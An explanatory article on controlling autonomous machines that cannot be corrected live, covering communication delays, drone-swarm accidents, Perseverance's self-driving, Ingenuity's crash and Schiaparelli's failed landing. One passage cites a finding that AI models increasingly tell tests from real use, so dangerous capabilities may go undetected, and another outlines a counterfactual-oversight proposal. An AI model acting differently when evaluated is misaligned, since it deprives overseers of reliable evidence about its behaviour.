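# Governing autonomous machines that cannot be corrected in operation: design limits, fail-safes and simulation

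## Why some machines cannot be corrected while they act

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each move. Most such machines work near somebody who can stop them, but spacecraft descending to Mars, submarines under polar ice, driverless cars in traffic and weapons that have lost contact with their operators have to complete at least some manoeuvres before any outside person could help. The people responsible for these machines control them beforehand by limiting what they may do, building in a safe response to trouble and testing them in simulation. The subject draws on aerospace engineering, robotics, safety law and human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines.

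### The time budget

Real-time intervention means that a person corrects or stops a machine soon enough to prevent the harm in question. Whether anyone can do so is largely a matter of arithmetic. Someone has to notice that something is wrong. Signals have to travel from the machine to the person and back. The person has to decide what to do, and the machine has to carry out the correction. Intervention works only if

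time to notice + time to communicate + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

This comparison is the time budget.

A Mars landing breaks the budget on communication alone. According to NASA's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile*, that rover's landing in February 2021 takes about seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere to standstill, while a radio signal needs more than 11 minutes to reach Earth. The rover is therefore on the ground before its team hears that the descent has begun, and a command sent at that instant would arrive some 15 minutes after touchdown. The delay changes as the planets move, and NASA gives a one-way range of about four to 24 minutes. With four minutes each way the command would still come a minute late. (NASA's distance for the closest approach, 35 million miles, works out nearer three minutes at the speed of light. That would leave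 about 45 seconds of the descent for everything else.)

On a road, even a short delay can make a correction too late. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, quotes a review that found about 85 to 95% of drivers respond within roughly 1.5 seconds to a clear stimulus in a straightforward situation. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) covers 37.5 metres in that time without slowing down. If an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, the car will reach it before a driver who needs the full 1.5 seconds can respond.

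That figure describes people who are already driving. Someone who is only supervising must take over first. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) reports an experiment in which people took an average of 2.63 seconds to detect a takeover request and respond to it. The researchers multiplied this by 1.35, a correction for surprise taken from earlier work, and treated the result, 3.55 seconds, as the limit of a safe takeover. At 25 metres per second, a car travels about 66 metres in 2.63 seconds and 89 metres in 3.55 seconds. The longer time is an estimated average, so if it is right, many surprised drivers will need even longer.

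Oversight weakens gradually between the road, where the time scale is seconds, and Mars, where it is minutes. In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) considered how real emergencies on the Apollo missions and the International Space Station would have gone with a slower link.

| Round-trip delay | What people on the ground can still do |
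|---|---|
| Near zero (space station) | Command the vehicle, watch the crew by video, step in at once |
| About 3 seconds (Apollo) | Most of this, but hands-on piloting passes to the crew |
| 5 to 10 seconds | In some incidents, no longer oversee the crew's actions effectively |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Advise, while the crew take some urgent decisions alone |
| Around 10 minutes or more | Plan and analyse, while the crew handle events as they happen |

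The steps above three seconds are informed guesses, because no mission data exist for them. They also assume a crew on board who can take over the tasks the ground can no longer do, whereas an uncrewed machine has only its own software and hardware to do them.

### Distance, lost links, speed and numbers

Distance is one of four reasons why the budget fails, and no improvement in radio equipment will remove it.

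A link can also drop out. On 6 April 2026 the Moon blocked radio contact between Earth and NASA's Orion capsule, which was carrying the Artemis II crew, for about 40 minutes. When the capsule re-entered the atmosphere on 10 April, the plasma that formed around it cut contact again. The Eurasia Review opinion piece *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* uses both episodes to argue that no mission should depend on Earth approving each important step.

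Some machines act too fast for people to correct them, even over a perfect communications link. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives the example of electricity grids, where automatic equipment balances loads within milliseconds and a human operator is too slow to prevent cascading failures.

Finally, one person may be responsible for more machines than anyone can attend to. Drone light shows are an extreme case. On 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones took off over Cockle Bay for the Vivid Sydney festival, and 89 of them fell. According to Cove (2026), in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*, 83 landed in the harbour and six on nearby ground and structures, including a bridge. No injuries were reported. SkyMagic, which flew the show, told SBS News (*The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*) that an unforeseen change in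 radio frequency had made the drones' positions less accurate. Some drones then began fail-safe landings. Others hit the geofence, a virtual perimeter around the show, and shut down, so they fell into the water instead of leaving the area.

A crew could hardly have steered 89 failing drones by hand, so each drone had to be able to respond on its own. A shortage of pilots was not necessarily the cause of the failure. SkyMagic blames radio interference, but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau is still investigating and has not yet given a cause. ATSB (2026) schedules the final report for the last quarter of the year.

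The person's part is clearer in an earlier accident. On 14 July 2023 a crew of two launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne and lost 427. The timeline in ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* draws on a recording of the control computer's screen. Fifteen seconds after the first take-off, the computer listed 45 drones with errors, and over the next half minute it added 78. The swarm then set off automatically for the show area, and within 30 seconds more than half the drones had errors. The pilot in command ordered the swarm to hold position, but had not selected any aircraft to receive the order. A second attempt succeeded 93 seconds after the launch command. About 40 seconds later the computer began to lose contact with almost 400 drones.

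The cause was wind at more than twice the drones' published limit of 8 metres per second. The pilot's screen showed the current wind speed throughout, but the pilot did not know the display existed, and the software gave no alert when the wind passed the limit. The pilot later told investigators that they would probably have ended the show if they had seen the reading.

Correction failed in Melbourne mainly because the problem was not noticed in time, so large numbers of machines are the easiest of the four causes to overcome. An alert, followed by one early command to the whole swarm, might have saved much of the fleet, whereas no alert would let anyone on Earth rescue a lander on Mars.

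### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe a supervisor's role by where it fits in the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot proceed until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the machine proceeds by itself while a person watches and can interrupt or take over. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine runs without routine human involvement, within constraints people set in advance. Sharma and Pursiainen add the human *in command*, who sets the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for calling in a person.

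The time budget determines whether such a label is true. A supervisor whose command cannot arrive in time is out of the loop, whatever their official role. Prior approval works despite almost any delay, provided that the machine can wait for it. A parked rover, for example, can wait until engineers on Earth approve its next drive. Remote assistance for driverless cars, in which a distant person answers the car's queries while the car controls its own motion, also depends on the car being able to wait. A spacecraft falling through an atmosphere cannot wait, so people can only be in command, a role they complete before the descent starts.

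### What a live overseer supplies, and how reliably

The Apollo records illustrate what is lost when no one can oversee an operation live. During Apollo 16, staff on the ground spotted loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and told his crewmate to deal with them before they caught on something. Later in the session, they stopped the crew from doing something that would have brought more dust into the cabin. During Apollo 13, controllers believed one fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left, but the usual procedure for saving the navigation data took about 20. They shortened it as they went, passing steps to the three astronauts and answering their questions. Parisi and colleagues doubt that this exchange would have worked even with a delay of 5 to 14 seconds, the range they expect for coming lunar missions.

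In these episodes, people noticed something that no automatic check was looking for, judged what mattered, and stopped an action before it did damage. A live overseer can also answer for the result. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) includes this accountability in "meaningful human control", a term from the debate over autonomous weapons. Such control requires that people understand the system and can intervene, and that responsibility for what the system does be traceable to them.

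In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the same operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. After about half an hour, even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators also struggle to take over because their skills fade without practice, and they need those skills most when the situation is already abnormal. Sharma and Pursiainen make a related point about crises, in which stress and too much information narrow people's attention and lead to more misjudgements.

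Extra time does not remove automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 46%. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 participants, Beck and colleagues found that people with favourable attitudes to AI were worse at catching its errors. Both experiments used tasks at a screen, and the size of the effect may differ for someone watching a moving vehicle. Still, a machine that nobody can correct should be compared with one supervised by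 real people, who get distracted and tend to trust the display.

### What takes the overseer's place

An **operating boundary** is the set of conditions, places and actions within which people permit a machine to act. For road vehicles the usual term is operational design domain. People use their judgement to set the boundary before the machine sets off. Eurasia Review suggests that a spacecraft's permission should specify the region or trajectory, the classes of action, the reserves that the craft must not touch, the conditions for recovering from trouble locally, and the decisions that need fresh approval. Under such a permission, a rover that lost track of its position and then found it again could resume its approved route, but could not drive onto ground whose hazards nobody had assessed. A written limit also needs a runtime monitor, an onboard check that compares the machine's behaviour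 with the boundary and triggers a response. The Melbourne drones had a published wind limit, and their control software had a wind reading, but nothing connected the two. Narrow boundaries also limit what a machine can achieve, since a spacecraft without permission to act on its own will miss a short-lived geological event that its instruments could have recorded.

A **fail-safe** is a mechanism that responds to a fault by moving the machine to a safe state, a condition it can enter and hold without causing harm. It replaces an overseer's command to stop, and the right way to stop depends on the machine. A rover can stand still, but an aircraft cannot pull over, as the roboticists Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts pointed out in ScienceAlert after the Sydney accident. It has to identify possible landing places, choose the one that puts the fewest people at risk and reach it, perhaps with a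 fault already on board. Such a machine needs to be fail-operational, meaning that it can keep working through a fault, because stopping would itself cause harm. Light-show drones can cut their motors, but this is safe only if the exclusion zone below keeps people out from underneath. A fail-safe that works for one machine can also be dangerous when many use it at once. Each of the Melbourne drones could fly back to its launch point by itself, but none had sensors for avoiding the others, and the ATSB noted that sending the whole swarm home at once would probably have caused multiple collisions.

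**Simulation** lets designers find problems before the machine meets them in operation. In a Monte Carlo simulation, they run the same task many times under randomly varied conditions and count how often something goes wrong. A digital twin, a detailed software replica of one particular machine, lets operators try out commands before sending them. Simulation is the nearest available replacement for a person who notices the unforeseen, but it is imperfect because a simulator contains only what somebody thought to include. Designers therefore need validation, which is evidence that a machine or simulator is good enough for its real use and does not just meet its written specification. Real-world rehearsal can also miss problems. SkyMagic told SBS News that the Sydney problem had not appeared in testing, in rehearsal or in the checks immediately before take-off. Bengio, Clare and colleagues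 (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that it has become more common for general-purpose AI models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape detection before release.

Whoever accepts the residual risk, the chance of harm left after all the safeguards, remains responsible for the result. They have to accept that risk before the machine starts.

A more speculative proposal from AI safety research, called "human in the counterfactual loop", would keep the overseer's judgement but remove the delay. For each decision, the machine predicts what a human overseer would say and treats that prediction as the overseer's verdict. A random draw sends a tiny share of decisions, for instance one in 100,000, to a real person, whose verdict may come long after the machine has acted. The machine cannot predict the draw, so it has to use the same method of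 prediction for every decision. The reviewer can spend hours on a choice that the machine had to make in milliseconds, and one reviewer could cover thousands of machines. The share of decisions sent to reviewers cannot fall to zero, because the predictor needs examples to learn from and the reviewers need to stay in practice.

A machine that acts on its prediction of what its overseer would decide can go wrong because the prediction is wrong, or because the overseer would have made the same mistake. Misprediction is the bigger worry for a machine out of contact, since it has few past verdicts to learn from when it meets a situation nobody foresaw. A Mars lander makes only one descent, so it would have to learn its overseers' answers almost entirely from simulated landings.

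## Driving and flying on Mars within limits set from Earth

A rover that has landed safely can wait for orders, and its operators plan around that. NASA's car-sized Perseverance rover has explored Jezero Crater and its surroundings since February 2021, collecting rock samples and looking for signs of ancient life. Its team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California sends instructions about once a sol, or Martian day, and learns the results later. Until January 2024, JPL flew Ingenuity, a small helicopter that had travelled to Mars with the rover, in much the same way. Both machines measured their own movement by tracking the ground with cameras, and both eventually reached ground with too few features to track. The rover stopped and waited for help, but the helicopter was in flight and crashed.

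### A drive, step by step

In spring 2022 the Perseverance team put most of its science aside for a month to reach an ancient river delta. The rover covered 5,063 metres in 31 sols (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023, *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*).

Planners drew the route weeks ahead on images from orbit, in which one pixel covers 30 to 60 centimetres of ground. The straight line to the delta was 2.4 kilometres long, but it crossed Séítah, a region of sand ripples and rocky outcrops. The planners expected the rover to advance less than 50 metres on many sols there, compared with 200 to 250 metres a sol on easier ground to the north. They chose the northern route, although it was twice as long.

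Planning for a drive usually started from the pictures the rover had taken at its last stop. JPL's drivers, called rover planners, used them to build a 3D model of the nearby ground, and typically laid out the first stretch of up to about 30 metres themselves. Beyond that, they placed waypoints roughly every 120 metres and let AutoNav, the rover's self-driving software, choose the path between them.

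They also marked keep-in zones, where the rover had to stay, and keep-out zones, which covered places such as crater rims and possible sand traps. People had to mark the sand because AutoNav analyses only the shape of the ground. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that soft soil and slipping wheels can spoil a path whose shape looks fine. AutoNav also had a fixed slope limit of 16 degrees, and every drive had a cut-off time. The motors had to be warm, the Sun had to stay out of the cameras' view, and the rover generally had to stand still for radio sessions, so the team could never plan more than four and a quarter hours of driving in a sol.

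The team simulated the commands before sending them. On sol 381, the planned commands produced a file too large for the simulation tool, and the tool failed. The team withdrew the whole drive, although nobody had found a hazard. It later avoided the problem by leaving some of the drive commands out of the model.

Once the rover starts moving, its cameras take about one pair of images per metre, and the software turns them into a height map. The map covers up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). According to *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021), the software ranks candidate paths, then tests the best ones for clearance by estimating the lowest and highest position each wheel could take and checking the worst case. If none of them passes, it works through the rest of the list. Meanwhile, a separate program,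 visual odometry, compares successive images to measure how far the rover has actually moved, which shows whether the wheels are slipping.

Most drives end when their time runs out, but a drive also ends if AutoNav finds no acceptable path. This happened on sol 385, when the route ran between two craters whose rims the planners had closed off with keep-out zones. The rover had driven about 470 metres under a three-sol weekend plan, and its position estimate had become less certain with distance. By then no path was sure to miss both zones, so the rover stopped after 14 metres that sol, as the planners had expected. They used new pictures to fix the rover's position on the map and check where the rims were, then sent it through the gap.

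At the start of each planning shift, an analyst reviews the latest data and decides whether driving may continue. The analyst checks whether a fault ended the drive early, whether all six wheels are on the ground, and whether there is a hazard under or near the rover. During the 2022 campaign the decision was "no-go" once, after a software bug restarted the rover's computer during a drive on sol 390. The rover went into standby and did not drive for the next four sols.

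The rover sometimes starts its next drive before people have reviewed the last one. Near the end of the campaign, data from Mars was arriving too late for the working day on Earth, so planners added waypoints to the existing plan without knowing how far along it the rover was. The rover kept track of which leg it had reached and continued from there. It covered 699.9 metres in three sols this way, a record for driving without human review.

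### How much of the driving is autonomous

*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover travelled in its first Mars year, or nearly two Earth years. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at over 90% of the 42.3 kilometres driven by 11 December 2025. On 11 October 2026 the total reached 45.22 kilometres, breaking the Opportunity rover's record for distance driven on another world. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* still gives AutoNav's share as about 90%, compared with about 5% for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit.

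These figures include some driving in which the software did not choose the path. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, break down the distance to September 2024 by mode:

| What the rover did about hazards | Share of distance |
|---|---|
| Mapped the ground and steered around them | 75% |
| Mapped the ground and stopped if one lay ahead | 1% |
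| Mapped the ground but followed the planners' path regardless | 15% |
| Followed the planners' path without mapping | 9% |

The "over 90%" figure is the sum of the first three rows. Three quarters is a better estimate of the share of steering that AutoNav has taken over from people, and that share had not changed by December 2025.

### Waypoints from an AI model

Choosing waypoints is slow work, and in December 2025 the Perseverance team tried giving it to a generative AI model, Anthropic's Claude. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives that used Claude's waypoints, of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned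 Mars Rover Drive*, it joined ten-metre segments into a path, reviewed and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's specialised programming language.

According to Anthropic, the engineers needed to make only minor changes. At one point the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images, and the drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had.

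The team also ran the commands through a digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings engineers use to monitor the rover's condition. JPL says this was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. Such a check can catch a command that the software would reject, or a path that would tilt the rover too far on the mapped terrain. It cannot establish that the map is right, however many variables it covers, because a sand ripple missing from the terrain data will not affect any of them.

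The rover completed both drives, but two successes are too few to show how often an AI planner would choose badly. AutoNav could also steer around obstacles between the waypoints, as it does when people plan the route. Claude took over a task in which people had time to correct it, because engineers reviewed the plan before it was sent to Mars. The engineers estimate that planning a route this way will take half as long.

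### When the limits do not fit the ground

AutoNav's 16-degree slope limit was deliberately cautious. Maimone and colleagues trace it to the worst performance of "Scarecrow", a test version of the older Curiosity rover, in pure sand. The limit hardly mattered for three years, but in March 2024 Perseverance entered steeper and rockier ground where AutoNav could find no path within its settings, and people had to plan the route in detail for two months. Engineers then raised the limit, relying on Monte Carlo studies to show that this would not harm overall performance, and rewrote parts of the software. They could not test all of it in time because their full-size test rover on Earth lacked some wheel motors, which were being used in another experiment. They left the untested features switched off when the new version went into use in August 2025.

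People can also be too optimistic about a slope. In September 2024 the rover began to climb a hill of 15 to 20 degrees that planners had considered simple because it looked like ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had already crossed. The soil turned out to be much looser. Drives repeatedly ended in faults because the wheels slipped too much, even with higher slip limits. The planners noticed rocks showing through on the northern side, thought the wheels might grip better there, and got the rover up by driving across the slope and backwards.

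Two months later Perseverance reached the featureless ground. Visual odometry had succeeded in 99.83% of attempts over the mission, but on one stretch of 75 metres it failed 34 times. On two sols the rover stopped with a fault, and the planners had several days to consider what to do. They knew that the ground was firm and, from the mechanical design, that the rover could free itself even after 20 metres of driving without forward progress. For the next drive they switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. The failures continued for 26 metres, until the ground became more varied and tracking returned to normal. Relaxing the safeguard was reasonable because the planners had established that the rover could recover from the worst result.

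### Ingenuity's last flights

Ingenuity's software worked out how the helicopter was moving from how surface features shifted between images taken by a downward-facing camera. To simplify the calculation, engineers built in the assumption that the ground was flat, and they chose the first airfield to fit that assumption. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Ingenuity Helicopter*, ground height on the early flights varied by about 10% of the flying height. The plan was for up to five flights in 30 days.

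The helicopter did so well that NASA kept it flying. Before the ninth flight, in July 2021, its chief pilot and chief engineer announced in NASA's *We’re Going Big for Flight 9* that it would cross Séítah, although the navigation software had no features for handling steep or uneven ground. They called the risk "significantly elevated", and their first stated reason for accepting it was that Ingenuity had proved robust so far. As precautions, they simulated the flight, reduced the speed where the ground dipped into a crater and set aside a landing area with a radius of 50 metres. The flight succeeded, but Ingenuity landed about 47 metres from the centre of that area, about three metres inside its edge, according to NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors*.

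*Mars helicopter Ingenuity aces 1st flight after major software update* explains that before flight 34 the team installed software that used elevation maps to correct for uneven ground. The helicopter no longer had to assume that the ground was flat, but its camera still needed surface features to track.

By January 2024 Ingenuity was flying over steep sand ripples with few features for its navigation system to track. The team lead, Travis Brown, told SpaceNews that the system was starting to have trouble on flight 70, though no more than the team had seen before. Flight 71, on 6 January, ended in an emergency landing after 71 metres of a planned 358, according to Universe Magazine's *Ingenuity made an early landing due to the “featureless” of Mars*. The helicopter landed at a horizontal speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times what its designers had allowed for, but did not appear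 to be damaged.

Twelve days later the team ordered a short vertical hop to work out where the helicopter was. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began its descent 19 seconds into the flight. At around 20 seconds the navigation system could no longer find enough features. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact. In the most likely scenario, it hit the side of a ripple at high horizontal speed and tipped over so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped. The investigators could not settle every detail, and the pilot Håvard Grip told SpaceNews that accumulated fatigue or unseen damage from flight 71 might have contributed.

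The Ingenuity helicopter was safe on the ground, but that safe state was of little use once it lost a good estimate of its own velocity, which it needed to land within its speed limits. A rover with the same problem only has to stop its wheels, though it has to stop them early enough. Spirit, for example, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

The accident also shows how success can take a machine outside the conditions it was designed and tested for. After 70 flights the team had good reason to trust the motors, batteries and blades, but even many flights over pebbly ground are poor evidence of how a camera will cope with bare sand. Perseverance has also driven further than the 20 kilometres engineers originally planned, but they extended its limit by testing. They ran the same types of wheel motor on Earth for the equivalent of 150 kilometres to approve 100, and found that the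 rover was using its brakes much more than their models had assumed.

### What a live driver would have added

Suppose that someone orbiting Mars could have driven Perseverance with almost no delay. The rover would not have gone much faster. Its gearing limits it to 4.2 centimetres per second, and up to December 2025 it averaged about 93 metres an hour when AutoNav was steering around hazards, against 82 when it simply followed a path from Earth. (The comparison is rough, because planners have had to use the second method on some of the hardest ground.)

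A live driver would have helped most when something went wrong. On sol 385, the driver could have looked at the crater rims and driven on. On the slippery hill, the driver would probably have made the same mistake as the planners, who had plenty of time to study the pictures and still thought it easy, but could have tried another route within minutes instead of waiting for the next sol. When Opportunity got stuck in a sand ripple in 2005, people on Earth needed 39 sols to get it out. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) uses that case to argue that rovers can now handle most normal driving themselves but cannot yet get themselves out of trouble. Some of the smaller interruptions are disappearing. In February 2026, Perseverance twice worked out its own position by matching its pictures to an orbital map, a job that had previously required people. The processor it uses for this has faulty memory,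 so the software accepts a position only when two runs agree.

No such driver was available, and the practical alternative to AutoNav was for people to inspect each stretch of ground before the rover crossed it. Planners usually laid out no more than 30 metres of a sol's drive themselves. At that rate, the 5,063 metres of the 2022 campaign would have taken about 169 sols of driving instead of 24. Even at 93 metres a sol, the farthest the rover had gone by December 2025 on a path planned entirely on Earth, it would have taken about 55. Perseverance also crossed a boulder field in six sols of driving. In JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023), the rover planner Tyler Del Sesto estimates that Curiosity would have needed about 12 more. AutoNav steered around rocks that the orbital images had not shown, and the sols it saved were available for science.

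Ingenuity could not have flown at all if it had needed a live pilot. A pilot close enough to avoid the signal delay would have had about 12 seconds between the loss of tracking and the landing. That might have been enough, because a person watching the video can make out ripples and shadows, whereas the software reduced each picture to a set of dots. The team on Earth could not have seen the first sign of trouble until minutes after the crash. Its real chance to intervene was in the 12 days between the last two flights, when it knew that the navigation had failed and the helicopter was safely on the ground. Even then, any flight out of the area had to begin over the same sand, and leaving Ingenuity parked would have preserved it but ended its work as a scout.

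## Landing on Mars and the Moon with no way to stop

The Ingenuity helicopter was safe whenever it stood on the ground, but a lander has no safe state until it touches down. It falls if its engines stop too early or run so long that they use up the propellant. It has to handle any fault during descent with the responses its designers gave it.

Those responses usually run together for the first time during the real landing. Way explains in *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* that nobody can test a complete Mars landing on Earth, because the gravity and atmosphere are too different. Engineers can open a parachute in a wind tunnel and fire an engine on a test stand, but they need a simulation to test all the parts together before the flight.

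### Eight thousand simulated landings

An end-to-end landing simulator combines many smaller models, including models of the atmosphere's density and wind at each height, gravity, the drag on the capsule, the pull of the parachute, the thrust of the engines and the errors of the sensors. It also contains the lander's guidance software, or a model of it, and feeds it the readings that the sensors would produce. At each small time step until the craft reaches the ground, the simulator uses the models to calculate the forces on the craft and moves it accordingly, and the software responds to the new readings.

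In a Monte Carlo study, engineers simulate the whole descent thousands of times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a set range. The simulator for NASA's Curiosity rover, which landed in August 2012, varied 682 inputs and recorded 4,834 results from every run.

Engineers then compare the spread of results with what the hardware can withstand, and the gap between them is the design margin. If too many runs come close to a limit, they can strengthen a part, change the trajectory or pick an easier landing site. Curiosity's capsule, for example, had a rotation limit of 120 degrees per second. Its low landing site gave it more air to slow down in, so engineers could wait to open the parachute until the capsule had slowed to Mach 1.7 (1.7 times the speed of sound) instead of Mach 2.05. This reduced the violent shaking that a parachute causes at supersonic speed.

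Way compared the real landing with 8,001 simulated ones. The capsule's rotation peaked at 69 degrees per second, and about one in six simulated landings peaked higher. The rover landed 2.4 kilometres from its target, closer than in about three quarters of the simulations.

Some of the simulator's predictions were also wrong. The capsule slowed so sharply in the thin upper atmosphere that one early phase ended sooner than in any of the 8,001 runs. Later, it took about two seconds longer than planned to slow to the speed for opening the parachute, and lost about 340 metres of height. Neither error did harm, because the guidance software corrected for the early braking and the landing site left plenty of height to spare. Safety margins can absorb small simulation errors as well as bad luck during the landing.

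### How Schiaparelli's altitude became negative

The European Space Agency (ESA) built the Schiaparelli lander to demonstrate landing technology for a later Mars rover. The lander crashed on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the official inquiry report, reconstructs the descent from data the lander sent to an orbiter on the way down.

| Seconds after the parachute fired | What happened |
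|---|---|
| About 1 | The parachute inflates and the capsule swings faster than its rotation sensor can measure |
| 40 | The front heat shield drops away as planned |
| 56 | The radar switches on and measures the distance to the ground correctly |
| 83 | The software begins to use the radar, although its readings have failed a consistency check for over five seconds |
| 86 | The parachute and back shell separate, far too early |
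| 88 | The engines start |
| 91 | The engines stop, at a height of about 3.7 kilometres |
| 125 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |
| 162 | Planned landing time |

The trouble began with the inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation and acceleration. The lander's software tracked the craft's orientation by adding up its rotation from moment to moment. When the capsule swung too fast, the sensor saturated, or reached the top of its range, and set a warning flag. While the flag was up, the software treated the capsule as turning steadily at the maximum rate, but it was actually swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second. By the time the flag cleared, the software's estimate of the craft's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, which is almost upside down.

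The flag stayed up for around one second, not the 15 milliseconds the engineers had expected, according to Spaceflight101's *One-Second Navigation Error at the Root of Schiaparelli Mars Lander Crash*. The error that reached 165 degrees in one second would have been about 2.5 degrees after 15 milliseconds, and Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would then probably have succeeded.

The wrong orientation did no damage until the radar came on. A radar measures the distance along its beam, known as the slant range, which the software has to convert into height:

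altitude = slant range × cos(angle between the beam and the vertical)

For a craft hanging straight down, the angle is zero, its cosine is 1, and the altitude equals the range. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97. With an illustrative range of 5 kilometres, the formula gives an altitude of about minus 4.8 kilometres. (An error of 2.5 degrees would have changed the result by about five metres.)

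The software was designed to release the parachute below a certain altitude, and the negative altitude it had calculated met that condition. It was also designed to stop the engines when the craft's energy, a combination of height and speed, fell below a threshold. At a true height of 3.7 kilometres, the calculated altitude would have been about minus 3.6 kilometres, contributing roughly −13,000 joules per kilogram to the energy total. Even the speed at which Schiaparelli finally hit the ground would have added only about 11,000, leaving the total negative. The engines therefore stopped after three seconds, the shortest time the control logic allowed, instead of the planned 30. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017), the lander then switched on its surface equipment while still falling.

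### One wrong assumption in both the lander and the simulator

ESA's engineers had also run Monte Carlo simulations of the landing, but their parachute model left out area oscillations, in which the canopy of a supersonic parachute repeatedly narrows and spreads, jerking the capsule below it. The inquiry found that these oscillations alone could explain the unexpected rotation. After the crash, engineers at NASA's JPL simulated Schiaparelli's parachute with their own, more detailed model, and the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit in a significant number of runs. The inquiry concluded that engineers should have expected the sensor to saturate.

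A million runs with the original parachute model would have been no more informative than a thousand, because every run would have had the same omission. The designers had also relied on this model when they decided they did not need to plan for saturation, so simulations using it could not test that assumption.

Some of the earlier simulations had produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second, a hint of the problem, but nobody followed up with a worst-case analysis, in which engineers choose the most unfavourable combination of conditions instead of relying on random draws to produce it. The inquiry recommended such an analysis, and also a much cruder parachute model, in which the pull varies in strength and direction, to test how much shaking the software could handle.

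The physical tests also had gaps. ESA's test bench connected many of the lander's electronic units to a simulated descent, but it could not subject the rotation sensor to the motion, so engineers used the sensor there only to check its electrical connections and the signs of its signals. The simulations used a mathematical model of the sensor written by the main contractor, not by the sensor's supplier. Nobody measured the flag's duration when the sensor was delivered, or tested how the sensor behaved when saturated. *The ExoMars Schiaparelli Entry, Descent and Landing Demonstrator Module (EDM) System Design* (Ball, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2022) describes full-scale wind-tunnel tests of the parachute's strength and deployment. A high-altitude drop test that ESA cancelled would not have helped, because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound. On Mars it opened at about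 Mach 2.05, the speed that Curiosity's engineers had chosen to avoid.

One remedy is a second simulator. Burkhart, Aaron and O'Farrell (2018) note in *DSENDS Simulation of Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing* that NASA's Mars programme requires more than one complete landing simulation. For the Perseverance rover, one produced the official results and JPL used another to check them. This can catch programming errors, but it catches a wrong assumption only if the two teams assumed different things. The other remedy is to test real hardware. In October 2017 NASA began firing full-size Mars parachutes on research rockets to see how they inflate at supersonic speed. Dutta, Queen and colleagues describe this programme in *ASPIRE Flight Mechanics Modeling and Post Flight Analysis*.

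Curiosity's successful landing also depended on an assumption shared by its software and its simulator. In the last seconds, the software estimated the rover's vertical speed partly from a simple model of Mars's gravity. The simulator used a model that was only slightly better, although a much more detailed one was available. Gravity at the landing site was weaker than the software assumed, so the rover came down about 0.1 metres per second slower than the intended 0.75. If the error had gone the other way, the rover could have reached or exceeded the limit of 0.85, putting a heavy load on its wheels and suspension. Way found the problem by examining data from a successful landing, but ESA's director general, Jan Woerner, said that if Schiaparelli's sensor had not saturated and the landing had succeeded, its engineers would probably have missed the other weak spots.

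### Checks that blame the wrong instrument

Schiaparelli's software detected that the radar readings disagreed with its own estimates. The designers had considered only one explanation for such a disagreement, a faulty radar. They had also reasoned that the craft could not land without the radar, so they designed the software to use it anyway after about five seconds. The software then combined a correct distance from the radar with its own wrong estimate of the craft's orientation.

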